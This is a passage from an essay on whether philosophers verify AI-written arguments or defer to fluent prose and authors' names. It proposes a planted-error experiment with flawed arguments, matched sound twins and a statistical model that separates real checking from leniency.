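The separate scores for each quality don't help much either. AI's lead was largest on coherence, which is close to fluency, and smallest on originality. We would expect this pattern if the appeal of smooth prose had raised the other scores, which psychologists call a halo effect, but also if the AI answers really were much better organised and only slightly more original.

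The raters are unlikely to have favoured the AI answers out of deference to AI, because they were not told who wrote each answer and most doubted AI's abilities. If some of them recognised the style, their doubts should have lowered the scores. The remaining explanations are that the raters checked the reasoning or that they responded to fluent prose. Meng and colleagues could have separated these by adding a copy of each answer with one step broken, since only raters who checked the reasoning would have marked the copy down. In the trials of physicians, the known diagnosis made a similar comparison possible.

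### An article, an estimate and a competition

In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that it knew the AI model Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose and approved the drafts. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor working with a PhD student.

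He also corrected some errors, which is better evidence of checking than a bare endorsement because it shows that he did not approve everything Claude wrote. But nobody knows how many errors the drafts contained, so his corrections don't give a detection rate. A colleague could have measured one by planting ten errors in a draft and counting how many he removed.

The journal lists Goldstein as the sole author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgements at the end of the article. Anyone who stops before then will have read an AI-written argument attributed to a human.

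Later that month the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*). According to the new policy, which associate editor Seth Lazar shared, journals identify talented researchers as well as spread knowledge, and there are few other ways to identify them. That reason would apply equally to a flawless article, so the ban does not imply a judgment of the quality of Goldstein's article. Goldstein had defended his method by its results, saying that his goal is to discover important new truths and that using AI well produces more of them (quoted in Linacre 2026, *Philosophically speaking*).

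Philosophers also judge a good deal of AI-assisted work without being told that AI was involved. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran an AI detector on papers from the journals *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo* and from two preprint archives. Noichl set the detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. In a sample of almost 12,000 published papers, the share above the threshold reached about 12% in 2026. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) describes this as the share of published philosophy involving some AI assistance, and notes Noichl's caveat that a different detector or threshold would change the figure.

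The detector is designed to flag any text that has passed through an AI system, and it is hard to tell prose that an AI system generated entirely from prose that it edited or translated. Some of the 12% may therefore be human arguments in AI-polished English. If fluency sways referees, authors could benefit from the polish without improving their arguments. Nobody has compared how sound the flagged and unflagged papers are, so the estimate cannot show whether this happens. Given the estimate, a paper from 2026 is a risky choice for a human-written control, and one from before November 2022 is safer.

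Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that philosophers have seen AI-written referee reports as well as AI-written articles, so some referees may not be reading the papers they review. Editors of several leading journals plan to discuss a joint response at New York University in April 2027. Weinberg also mentions efforts to measure how well AI systems do philosophy, including a contest and a study that Daily Nous covered on 25 September 2026.

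The AI Philosophy Competition, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organise with funding from Forethought, invited essays on any philosophical topic. Entrants could submit up to three essays, each with a report explaining how they had produced it. AI had to generate most of each essay, though people could give some guidance. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 set aside for creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

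The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and other prominent philosophers, so the results will show what very capable readers think of the best AI-written essays available. But the competition has no human-written entries for comparison, and the judges know that every essay is mostly AI's work. They also have to rank the essays, which they can do without endorsing any of them. Other philosophers may later examine a winning essay closely. If they find a fatal flaw that the judges missed, the judges will have approved at least that step of the argument without verifying it. If they find no such flaw, the judges may have checked carefully or may have been lucky with the essay.

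### When a human author's name is evidence

Some deference to authors is reasonable, but philosophers disagreed in July 2026 about how much. Schwitzgebel counts an expert's authorship as evidence that a text deserves attention. He says readers can likewise treat publication in *Ethics* as evidence about an article's quality, because they believe several experts have judged it by demanding standards. He also thinks experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they may not be aware of, and that these are missing from AI-written prose that an author only assents to afterwards.

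In the discussion on Daily Nous, Dale Miller granted that knowing the author helps him decide whether to read an unpublished paper, but doubted that authorship matters much once the journal *Ethics* has accepted it. Another commenter replied that published papers vary greatly in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far longer than any referee. Miller agreed about philosophers he respects, but was less sure that a paper by a human he knew nothing about deserved more attention than one by an AI system. If he is right, much of the evidence that authorship gives about a paper's quality comes from the author's record, and being human adds little.

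Matthew Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be worth reading if an AI system had found it. A proof is the easiest case for his view that AI-written work can be worth reading, since mathematicians can check every line and then disregard who wrote it. Philosophers have no equally decisive way to settle whether an argument works, so an author's record matters more to them.

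Eli Alshanetsky shared Schwitzgebel's view of expert word choice but worried about requiring human authorship for publication. He argued that without a public way to verify authorship, journals would have to rely on pledges and on editors' sense of what sounds human. That could favour authors the editors already trust, which is the bias that anonymous review is meant to prevent.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if a reader treats authorship and review as separate evidence about an argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of arguments by respected colleagues are sound, compared with 40% of arguments by AI systems. A reviewer approves 80% of sound arguments and 30% of flawed ones, whoever wrote them. After she approves an argument, a reader should be about 86% confident in it if a colleague wrote it and 64% confident if an AI system did, so Schwitzgebel is right that the source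 still matters after a competent check.

Now suppose the reviewer approved her colleague's argument because of the name on it, and would have approved a broken version too. The reader's confidence should stay at 70%. If he knows the author's name and mistakes the approval for a check, he will count the same evidence twice and arrive at 86%. The reviewer may have been reasonable to trust her colleague, and she misleads others only if she lets them think she tested the argument.

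A human author has normally worked through an argument at least once while writing it, but an AI-written argument may not have had even that check. If a philosopher agrees with an AI system's argument and submits it without checking it, and a referee approves it on the assumption that the philosopher did, both have approved an argument that neither verified.

### The nearest thing to a planted-error test

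*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than any of these cases to testing whether expert readers can tell good philosophical reasoning from bad. The dataset is a collection of criticisms for evaluating AI systems on questions with no agreed answer or method, which include most of philosophy. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reasoned that people who cannot agree on whether utilitarianism is true can often agree on whether a particular objection to it succeeds.

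The collection contains 951 critiques of 442 positions in fields such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. AI models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people scored the collection by hand, although Emery Cooper scored 946 of the critiques. The raters judged, among other things, how central the criticised point was to the position, how strong the criticism was and whether its claims were correct. A short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes to score.

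One example shows how much can depend on a single step. The position is a supposed proof that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique makes the plausible but mistaken objection that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and somebody who rejected morality altogether could accept it. A second critique opens with almost the same words but is directed at the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. Because these include her moral beliefs, the premise amounts to the moral claim that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

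Three raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an AI model, gave the first critique 0.9 and praised its insight. The second critique is longer, but the two begin so similarly that the raters could hardly have told them apart by style. They must have followed the reasoning or already known where the trick was.

This is still not a planted-error test, because nobody had independently established which critiques were flawed. Cooper and colleagues measure AI models against the raters' scores, so there is no separate answer key for checking the raters. Some raters had also written critiques for the collection.

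Knowing who or what had written a critique may also have influenced the scores. The team hid this information after some early ratings, but they acknowledge that AI authorship was often obvious. The AI-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the team's own long critiques were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues therefore suspect that an AI judge could score well by picking up on such differences without assessing the arguments. A human rater who marked down whatever sounded like AI would likewise often agree with a colleague who had checked each critique.

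The team deliberately added many AI-written critiques on which its best AI judges disagreed, along with some that those judges had wrongly rated highly. The low scores therefore don't show that AI models are generally poor critics either.

The team's record of revised scores may be more useful for studying human judgment. When raters gave very different scores to the same critique, they discussed it. A rater who had overlooked something could enter a new score with an explanation, and the original stayed on file. A researcher could use these revisions to count how often a careful reader missed a point that a colleague noticed. The count would leave out anything every rater missed, which is the usual problem with natural errors.

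None of the studies described here put a known flaw into an argument and then asked philosophers to judge it. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for work in which philosophers graded AI-written philosophy found no such experiment, but neither search was specifically for planted flaws, so such an experiment may still exist. Cooper and colleagues' survey of related work lists several studies of how well people or AI systems criticise flawed work, but these concentrate on subjects such as computer programming, where nobody disputes what counts as an error.

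## Building flawed arguments and their controls for philosophers

To fill this gap, experimenters could give each philosopher six short arguments, about half of them with one planted flaw, and ask whether each argument works. The earlier tests of reviewers and physicians solved many of the practical problems, but philosophy adds another. Philosophers seldom agree on which conclusions are true, so it may seem impossible to plant an error.

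Experimenters can know that an argument fails without knowing whether its conclusion is true. Two philosophers who disagree about animal rights can agree that a defence of those rights uses the word "interest" in two senses, or that it credits Kant with a view he rejected. They only have to compare one part of the text with another, or the text with the source it describes.

Cooper and colleagues found some support for this when they tested how closely their raters agreed. Four raters scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of these. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours and narrowed most of the large ones to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. They largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. Three large disagreements remained, over what a text meant, how compelling an intuition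 was, and whether a position had already allowed for the criticism.

The raters were colleagues on one project, and a gap of 0.3 is still wide. Experimenters should therefore choose flaws that leave little room for interpretation. Some philosophers reject parts of standard logic, but this is a smaller problem because most of their alternatives permit fewer inferences, so a step that is invalid in standard logic is usually invalid in those alternatives too.

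### Flaws that experimenters can plant

Six kinds of flaw are suitable, though each has a weakness as a test item.

| Flaw | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Invalid step** | All duties bind us. Some promises are not duties. So some promises do not bind us. | Readers may supply a premise that repairs it |
| **Equivocation** | Every law has a lawgiver. Nature has laws. So nature has a lawgiver. | Readers may give "law" one meaning throughout and reject a premise instead |
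| **Circularity** | Memory is reliable, because we remember that it has usually been right. | The conclusion may follow, so checking validity is not enough |
| **Contradiction** | Intentions never affect what is permissible. Two pages later, a doctor's intention makes an injection permissible. | Readers may take the claims to be about different things |
| **Misreported source** | Mill thought that pleasures differ only in amount. | Readers must know the source or have it in front of them |
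| **Deleted premise** | Crabs guard their wounds. So crabs feel pain. | Readers may think the premise too obvious to state |

Experimenters should not count a disputed premise as a planted flaw. If an argument assumes that only pleasure is good in itself, a hedonist philosopher may check every step and still approve it.

They should also avoid looser fallacies. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of arguments into which an AI model inserted fallacies, including informal ones such as slippery slopes, appeals to authority and loaded language. Whether an appeal to authority is a mistake depends on how good the authority is. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) used news comments containing such fallacies and note that even expert annotators often disagreed about them.

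A test should include several kinds of flaw, because a reader who is good at spotting one may be poor at spotting another. In *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies*, Berkle, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) asked 323 students whether 18 short arguments were convincing, and why. Skill at spotting invalid steps and hasty generalisations was partly separate from skill at spotting circular and irrelevant reasoning. Berkle and colleagues suggest this is because a circular argument is valid, so its form does not reveal the flaw.

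### One argument in three versions

An argument about moral disagreement can show how a flawed text and its sound twins fit together. It begins with a definition: a theory of moral disagreement is complete if, for each disagreement, it names something that explains it. The flawed version then reads:

1. Every moral disagreement is explained by some bias.
2. So some bias explains every moral disagreement.
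3. So a complete theory of moral disagreement could appeal to a single bias.

Suppose there are only two moral disagreements, one about taxes and one about foreign aid. Self-interest explains the first, and loyalty to one's own country explains the second. Every disagreement then has a bias that explains it, but no single bias explains both. Step 1 is therefore true, but step 2 is false in the sense that step 3 needs.

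Logicians call this mistake a quantifier shift, because it swaps the order of "every" and "some". If E(b, d) means that bias b explains disagreement d, step 1 is ∀d ∃b E(b, d), or "for every disagreement there is a bias that explains it". Step 2 has to be ∃b ∀d E(b, d), or "there is a bias that explains every disagreement". The second formula implies the first, but not vice versa.

There are two natural ways to repair the argument.

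| Version | What changes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed** | | A complete theory could appeal to a single bias |
| **Twin with a weaker conclusion** | Step 2 becomes "So no moral disagreement lacks a bias that explains it" | A complete theory could appeal to biases alone |
| **Twin with an added premise** | A new premise after step 1: "Any bias that explains one moral disagreement explains them all" | A complete theory could appeal to a single bias |

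Both twins are valid, but each also differs from the flawed version in other ways. One has a weaker conclusion, which is easier to believe. A philosopher who distrusts bold claims would approve that twin and reject the flawed version without checking either argument, and so look like a careful reader.

The other twin keeps the bold conclusion but is longer, and its new premise is hard to believe. A philosopher who checked the logic properly might still reject the argument because of that premise. The premise also draws attention to whether one bias is at work or many, which the flawed version doesn't address.

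Experimenters can reduce these problems by using both twins and giving each version to different readers. If philosophers reject the flawed version much more often than the twin with the added premise, the boldness of the conclusion cannot be the reason, since both versions share that conclusion. If they also reject it more often than the weaker twin, the missing sentence cannot be the whole reason, since that twin lacks it too. They might still be rejecting bold claims that have little support, so experimenters also need to ask them where the argument goes wrong.

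Some differences are easy to remove. Experimenters can add a harmless sentence to the shorter versions to equalise length. They can introduce the disputed claims with "suppose that" and ask only whether the conclusion follows. In the actual test, they would spread the three steps over two pages with examples and replies to objections, because most philosophers would too easily spot a quantifier shift in a bare three-line argument.

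### Readers who repair the gap

Philosophers learn to read charitably, which means looking for the most sensible version of what an author says. A charitable reader may repair a planted flaw without mentioning it or even noticing it.

Specialists disagree about whether a famous example of the quantifier shift, from Aristotle, is a fallacy. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, describes how Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Geach and others accused Aristotle of moving from the claim that every pursuit has some end to the claim that there is some end for which we pursue everything. *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021) argues that the passage contains no fallacy if one follows the wording of a particular manuscript. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, defends a charitable reading of a different claim in the same passage, which at first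 appears false. If specialists can read Aristotle this generously, a participant may read an unfamiliar text the same way.

The flaw is easier to miss because the English sentence "Some bias explains every moral disagreement" is ambiguous. It can mean that one bias explains them all, or that each disagreement has some bias or other behind it. On the second reading, step 2 only repeats step 1 and is valid. The mistake then moves to step 3, which depends on the first reading. Experimenters could write "one and the same bias" in step 2, but this would make the flaw more obvious. It is better to keep the natural wording and accept either step as the location of the flaw.

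Examples can also make the argument harder to repair. If the text already states that self-interest explains the dispute about taxes but not the one about foreign aid, readers can't repair the argument by assuming that one bias explains everything. A twin that added this premise would contradict its own examples, so only the weaker twin could serve as a control.

After giving a verdict, each reader should say whether she had to add anything to make the argument work. If a philosopher approves the argument but writes "assuming one bias lies behind all of them", she has found the gap, and experimenters should count this as a detection. If she approves it and adds nothing, she has either missed the gap or repaired it without noticing. Either way, her approval would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the argument works as written.

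### Checking the items before the experiment

An argument's author can't be the only judge of whether its flaw is real. Perhaps 12 philosophers who take no other part in the study would each read one version of each argument and look for mistakes. Experimenters would then point out the altered step and ask them whether it defeats the argument.

The first stage, the search, tests whether a competent reader who is trying can find the flaw. If fewer than half of the panel find it, a participant who misses it may lack skill rather than care. The second stage tests whether philosophers accept that it is a flaw. Experimenters could keep an item only if at least 11 of the 12 agree that it is flawed, and no more than one reader of each sound twin thinks the twin has a fatal mistake. Setting this rule in advance prevents them from later dropping items that give awkward results.

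The rule will not catch every contested item. If 5% of philosophers would defend the altered step, the item has an 88% chance of passing. That chance falls to 27% if 20% would defend the step, and to 2% if 40% would. A larger panel would catch more contested items but leave fewer philosophers available to take part.

Experts disagree about supposed errors often enough to make such a rule necessary. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had specialists in law, surgery and the invented language Lojban review AI-written arguments sentence by sentence. They set aside every sentence that only one reviewer had criticised, which removed 16% to 23% of the sentences, depending on the subject.

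For another collection, experts, most with doctorates, were asked to improve AI-written wrong solutions to difficult science questions. Each solution had to be subtle enough to fool a non-expert, but other experts had to be able to agree on which step contained the first error. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts, so experimenters who use AI to write flawed philosophy should expect to edit most of it. A single clear first error is a good requirement for flawed philosophical arguments too.

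Cooper and colleagues' raters disagreed most often about what a text meant and how much detail a critique needed. Experimenters should therefore begin each argument with its intended conclusion and its assumptions. If the panel still disagrees about what an argument means, experimenters should rewrite or drop it.

Because the panel's members are searching for a flaw, their results cannot show how hard it is to find in ordinary reading. Measuring that requires a pilot with different people under the conditions of the real experiment. The kind of flaw does not reliably predict how hard it is to find. Berkle and colleagues gave students a point only for a correct verdict with an adequate reason. On the three arguments with invalid steps, 11%, 29% and 39% of the students earned the point. The average across all 12 flawed arguments was about 25%, which leaves little room to detect a further drop.

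It is reasonable to keep flaws that 30% to 70% of pilot readers find. A pilot with 20 readers is only a rough filter, since a flaw that ten of them find could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The pilot will still identify flaws that nearly everyone or nearly nobody finds.

The pilot would also show which sound twins readers reject too often. Berkle and colleagues' sound arguments gave good but not conclusive reasons, as most everyday arguments do. A philosopher who expects a proof could fairly reject all of them. Experimenters can avoid this by using valid arguments as twins and telling readers to judge whether the conclusion follows.

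### Origin, label and style

The experiment needs to vary four things independently.

| Factor | Versions | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Soundness** | Flawed or sound | Can philosophers tell the difference? |
| **Origin** | AI or human | Are flaws harder to find in AI-written text? |
| **Source label** | AI, human or none | Does the supposed author change the verdict? |
| **Prose** | Polished or plain | Does fluency hide flaws? |

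Experimenters have to vary origin and label separately to tell a response to the text from a response to its supposed author. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that experiments on source labels usually vary only the label and use only human-made material, so they cannot measure the effect of the true source.

Nahar and colleagues gave 505 Americans 32 short comments on news stories, half of them fallacious. Each person saw either one label saying who had written the comments or no label. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, people gave fallacious comments an average of 3.35 with a human label, 2.53 with an AI label, and 2.40 with no label. They rated sound comments similarly under every label. The human label therefore seems to have made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad, while the AI label changed little. But people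 had written all the comments with AI assistance, so the experiment can't show whether AI-written fallacies are harder to spot.

Varying the actual author and the label independently can separate their effects. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people judged advice written by an AI system or a person, with labels that did not always match the actual author. They rated the AI-written advice higher in quality (4.05 compared with 3.46) regardless of the label, but rated advice labelled as AI-written less emotionally empathetic (3.08 compared with 3.41). If the labels had always been accurate, the study could not have separated these opposite effects.

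Fully crossing the four factors gives 24 combinations. Since the label is only a line above the text, each topic needs eight texts, or 96 for 12 topics. A smaller first experiment could use 48 texts. Six topics would vary origin while keeping one style, and the other six would vary style using only AI-written texts. This experiment could not show whether polish hides flaws better in AI-written arguments than in human ones.

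Each philosopher should read only one version of an argument and should probably see the same label throughout. Someone who sees "AI" on three arguments and "human" on three others will guess what the study is about and may try to be fair. However, using one label per person might understate the effect of labels in journals, where readers expect both AI and human work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes a study of Airbnb profiles in which an AI label reduced trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles.

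This design gives some participants false labels. Experimenters who object to that could use the method of *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), which told people truthfully whether the abstract they were editing was AI-generated. They could show half of the philosophers the true source and the other half no source. This would measure the effect of an accurate label on each kind of text. It would not show what happens when philosophers believe that a person wrote an AI system's argument, as some readers of Goldstein's article may have done.

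### Matching the human-written arguments

Unmatched texts can make a comparison of AI and human writing almost impossible to interpret. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked 129 students to rate the logic of two passages on the same topic. The AI passage was clearly organised but cited invented studies, while the human passage was vivid and fluent but wandered from the point. Students who preferred the human passage often mistook its smoothness for logic, and those who preferred the AI passage believed the invented studies were real. The human passage received higher average scores, but the passages differed in so many ways that this result is weak evidence about AI and human arguments in general.

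For a closer match, experimenters could give the same numbered outline to a philosopher and an AI system, ask each for about 800 words, and then break the same step in both arguments. Several philosophers and several AI models should take part so that the results don't depend on one author's habits, and the philosophers should write under supervision so that they don't use AI. The panel can then compare the two sound versions in each pair for reading time and how difficult they seem, and experimenters can replace badly matched pairs.

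Philosophical AI systems may provide argument outlines suitable for planting errors. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that records each argument's premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. An experimenter could alter one of these entries and know exactly what had changed. Clay also invites philosophers to help decide what would count as success for such systems. One criterion could be whether the systems' reviewers pass a planted-error test.

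With a shared outline, the AI system no longer chooses the argument. The experiment would therefore test whether philosophers miss flaws in AI-written prose, but not whether AI systems invent arguments with flaws that are unusually hard to see. To help test that, experimenters could take short arguments from essays in the *AI Philosophy Competition*, repair any faults that the panel finds, and ask philosophers to write matching ones.

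Even well-matched texts may reveal who wrote them. More than 90% of Cun and colleagues' students correctly identified the AI passage, though this was only one pair of texts. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people distinguished AI-written justifications for moral and other choices from human ones better than chance, but were right less than 75% of the time. A philosopher who recognises an AI system's style in a text labelled as human-written may stop trusting the experimenters.

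Style can also influence a verdict directly. In a discussion of the Daily Nous post *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Graham Harman said that when he suspects AI wrote a paper, it is usually because of faults that would lead him to reject it anyway. In one recent submission, he said, at least half of the sentences were little more than lists of terms.

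The plain versions can reduce this problem. One editor could rewrite all the arguments, AI and human, in the same short, plain sentences without changing any step. If philosophers then can't guess the source, differences in how they judge AI and human texts are unlikely to come from recognising an author. The polished versions should keep the smooth transitions and signposts that AI systems typically produce, since these may make a flaw hard to notice. The panel should see the edited texts, because an editor can easily repair or add a flaw by accident.

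### The questions for each argument

After reading an argument, each philosopher would answer these questions in order:

1. Does the conclusion follow from what the argument assumes?
2. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%?
3. Which step is the weakest, and why?
4. Did you have to add anything to make the argument work?
5. Do you believe the conclusion?

Everyone should name a weakest step, including readers who approve the argument and readers of sound twins. If the question appeared only after a rejection, participants might approve arguments to save time, and those who noticed a gap but thought it harmless would have nowhere to say so. The question about belief comes last because asking it earlier might encourage readers to judge the conclusion instead of the argument.

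Participants must give their verdict before they are asked about the weakest step, because that question could prompt them to check an argument they would otherwise have trusted. They should not be able to change their verdict afterwards. The question may still make them more careful with the next argument, so their first verdict best reflects how they ordinarily read. Randomizing the order of the arguments lets experimenters compare first verdicts separately.

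A reader can correctly reject an argument without finding the planted flaw. Recchia and colleagues measured how often experts gave the right verdict and how often they identified the problem. A clinician judged correctly whether an AI model's medical answer was right 58% of the time, but identified the known problem in only 34% of the flawed answers. Programmers reviewing explanations of computer code gave the right verdict 92% of the time and identified the problem 60% of the time. When an explanation reached the right verdict about the code through bad reasoning, they identified the problem in only 26% of cases. This case most resembles a flawed philosophical argument for a conclusion the reader already accepts.

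Some of these experts may have found real problems missing from the answer key. The location of an error can also be ambiguous. When Recchia and colleagues gave an AI model both the correct and the flawed solutions to difficult science problems, the model named the same first error as the experts only 74% of the time. In the argument about bias, one philosopher might object to step 2 and another to step 3 for the same reason.

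Two people who do not know the label or the true author should score the explanations. They should give credit for the right reason even if the reader names a neighbouring step. They should not give credit for the right step without a reason, because someone who picks one of eight steps at random will be right one time in eight. Berkle and colleagues were more lenient and accepted any criticism of the quality of the reasoning. That suits a test of general skill, but it would give philosophers credit for complaints unrelated to the planted flaw.

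### What participants should know

About half of the arguments should be flawed, as in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. This keeps the number of philosophers needed manageable, though it will probably make them more suspicious than usual. Each philosopher should receive two to four flawed arguments out of six, so that nobody can work out the last answer by counting.

Experimenters should tell participants that some arguments may contain deliberate mistakes, but not how many, because a number could change how they read. Partway through their study, Recchia and colleagues told clinicians that the AI model was right only 20% of the time. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%, while agreement among the other clinicians stayed at about 54%. The questions differed before and after the announcement, so this is only weak evidence.

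Participants should also agree in advance to a study in which some information about authors may be missing or inaccurate. At the end, experimenters should ask participants who they think wrote the arguments and whether they remember the label. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, 415 of the 505 people identified their label correctly.

Debriefing should happen in two stages. As soon as a philosopher finishes, experimenters should correct any misreported sources, so that she does not repeat a false claim about Mill in a lecture. They can reveal the other flaws and the true authors once everyone has taken part, since early participants might otherwise tell later ones. Each philosopher should then be able to see her own results privately and withdraw them. No published report should identify individuals, and in a small field even a description such as "a senior Kant scholar" could do so.

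Supervising participants is the simplest way to keep them from handing the task to an AI system. The students in Cun and colleagues' study completed their first questionnaire in class within 30 minutes, with a researcher present. Philosophers could work in a quiet room at a conference or in their own department, on computers without internet access. Six arguments at 20 minutes each would take two hours. Experimenters would need to provide any sources on paper. Participants might also read more carefully than they would at home.

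Experimenters should also pay the philosophers properly. In a discussion on Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, Mike Gregory pointed out that most reviewers are overworked academics with almost no incentive to write reviews. Payment should not depend on how many flaws the philosophers find, because that would reward them for objecting to everything.

If supervision is impossible, participants should be able to admit to using AI without losing their payment. Experimenters can run every argument through several AI systems beforehand to see which flaws they find and how they describe them. A philosopher whose explanations closely match those of the AI systems may have used one, but a match is not proof, because people who notice a clear flaw tend to describe it in similar ways.

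## Telling checking from deference in the results

Suppose the philosophers approved 86% of the sound arguments and 50% of the flawed ones. These rates do not directly show how many philosophers checked the arguments, because someone who checks can miss a flaw and someone who doesn't may still reject an argument. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, connects the two rates to what the philosophers did.

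In the model, a reader checks an argument with probability v. If she checks, she approves a sound argument with probability s and catches the flaw in a broken one with probability q. If she doesn't check, she approves with probability g whether the argument is sound or flawed, perhaps because it reads well or because she trusts its source. The approval rates are then:

sound arguments: vs + (1 − v)g

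flawed arguments: v(1 − q) + (1 − v)g

Non-checkers add the same amount, (1 − v)g, to both rates. Subtracting one rate from the other removes it and leaves the approval gap:

gap = v(s + q − 1)

Checking in this model is looser than verification, so the share of readers who verify the broken step is only vq.

The table shows three cases with s = 0.9 and q = 0.7. In the first, readers think a person wrote the arguments. The other two show different ways an AI label might change their verdicts.

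| Case | v | g | Sound approved | Flawed approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human label** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| **AI label halves checking** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| **AI label makes non-checkers more lenient** | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

If half of the arguments are flawed, overall approval rises from 68% to 74% in both AI cases, so overall approval alone can't show whether reviewers are checking less or being more lenient. The difference between their approval rates for sound and flawed arguments does show this, because it halves when they check less and stays the same when they are more lenient.

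The famous surgeons' names may have had the second kind of effect, because they raised approval without clearly changing how many errors reviewers found. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a similar pattern with AI advice. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others received AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. The recommendations made people more willing to say the theme was present, lowering their criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, but did not significantly change how well they could tell whether it was present (d′). Another group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and their criterion was about the same as that of people working alone.

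Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task were better at it, but that their knowledge had no effect on their criterion. They conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the study is weak evidence about philosophers.

### Few checkers or poor checkers

A small gap can mean that few readers checked or that many checked badly. These three invented groups would produce exactly the same approval rates, 0.86 for sound arguments and 0.50 for flawed ones:

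| Group | v | s | q | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Some check, fairly well** | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Most check, less well** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Everyone checks, less well** | 1 | 0.86 | 0.5 | – |

A reminder to check might help the first group but would not help the third, whose members already check and still miss half of the flaws.

Experimenters could tell these groups apart by instructing some philosophers to check every step. If all of them do so, v is 1 and the gap is s + q − 1, which is 0.60 for the first group in the table. Dividing the ordinary gap by the instructed gap gives the share who check without being told to, which is 0.36 ÷ 0.60 = 0.6 for the first group. The same calculation gives 0.9 for the second group and 1 for the third.

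The estimate of v is accurate only if the instruction makes everyone check and changes nothing else. If one philosopher in ten ignores it, the instructed gap is 0.54 and the estimate rises to 0.67. If everyone follows it but it makes checkers more thorough, so that they catch 80% of flaws instead of 70%, the estimate falls to 0.51. If the people who don't normally check would catch only 50% when instructed, the estimate rises to 0.69.

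There is some evidence that instructions can change how people understand a task as well as whether they check their work. Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019), in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, subtly changed the instructions for a logic problem and saw a strong improvement in accuracy, even among people trained in logic, which they attribute to how people understood the task. Experimenters should therefore describe the task to both groups in the same words and add only a request that one group check each step.

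Comparing labels requires only the weaker assumption that checkers are equally good under both labels. If the gap is 0.36 under the human label and 0.18 under the AI label, the rate of checking is half as high under the AI label, whatever the instructed gap is. Experimenters can test the assumption by instructing some philosophers under each label to check. If both instructed groups have a gap of about 0.60, the AI label has probably not made checkers worse.

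Comparisons of polished and plain prose need instructed groups even more, because the style of a text could affect how easy it is to check. In *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014), 76 students judged logic problems in either a clear font or a hard-to-read one. Those with the hard-to-read font were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, with a sensitivity of 0.51 compared with 0.92. This is a reason not to assume that easier reading always hides mistakes, although the study varied font rather than prose style. Polished prose might make philosophers check less but more accurately, and the two effects could cancel out in the gap.

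The philosophers' explanations give a second estimate of v. In the model, the share of readers who reject a flawed argument and correctly identify its flaw is vq, which is 0.42 in the first case. Among instructed readers it is q, or 0.70, so the estimate of v is again 0.42 ÷ 0.70 = 0.6. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong somewhere. For example, some checkers may find the flaw and approve the argument anyway because they can see how to repair it.

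### What an approval is worth

The weight of an approval is again the approval rate for sound arguments divided by the approval rate for flawed ones. The weight of a rejection is the rejection rate for flawed arguments divided by the rejection rate for sound ones. The percentages below are for someone who initially thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed.

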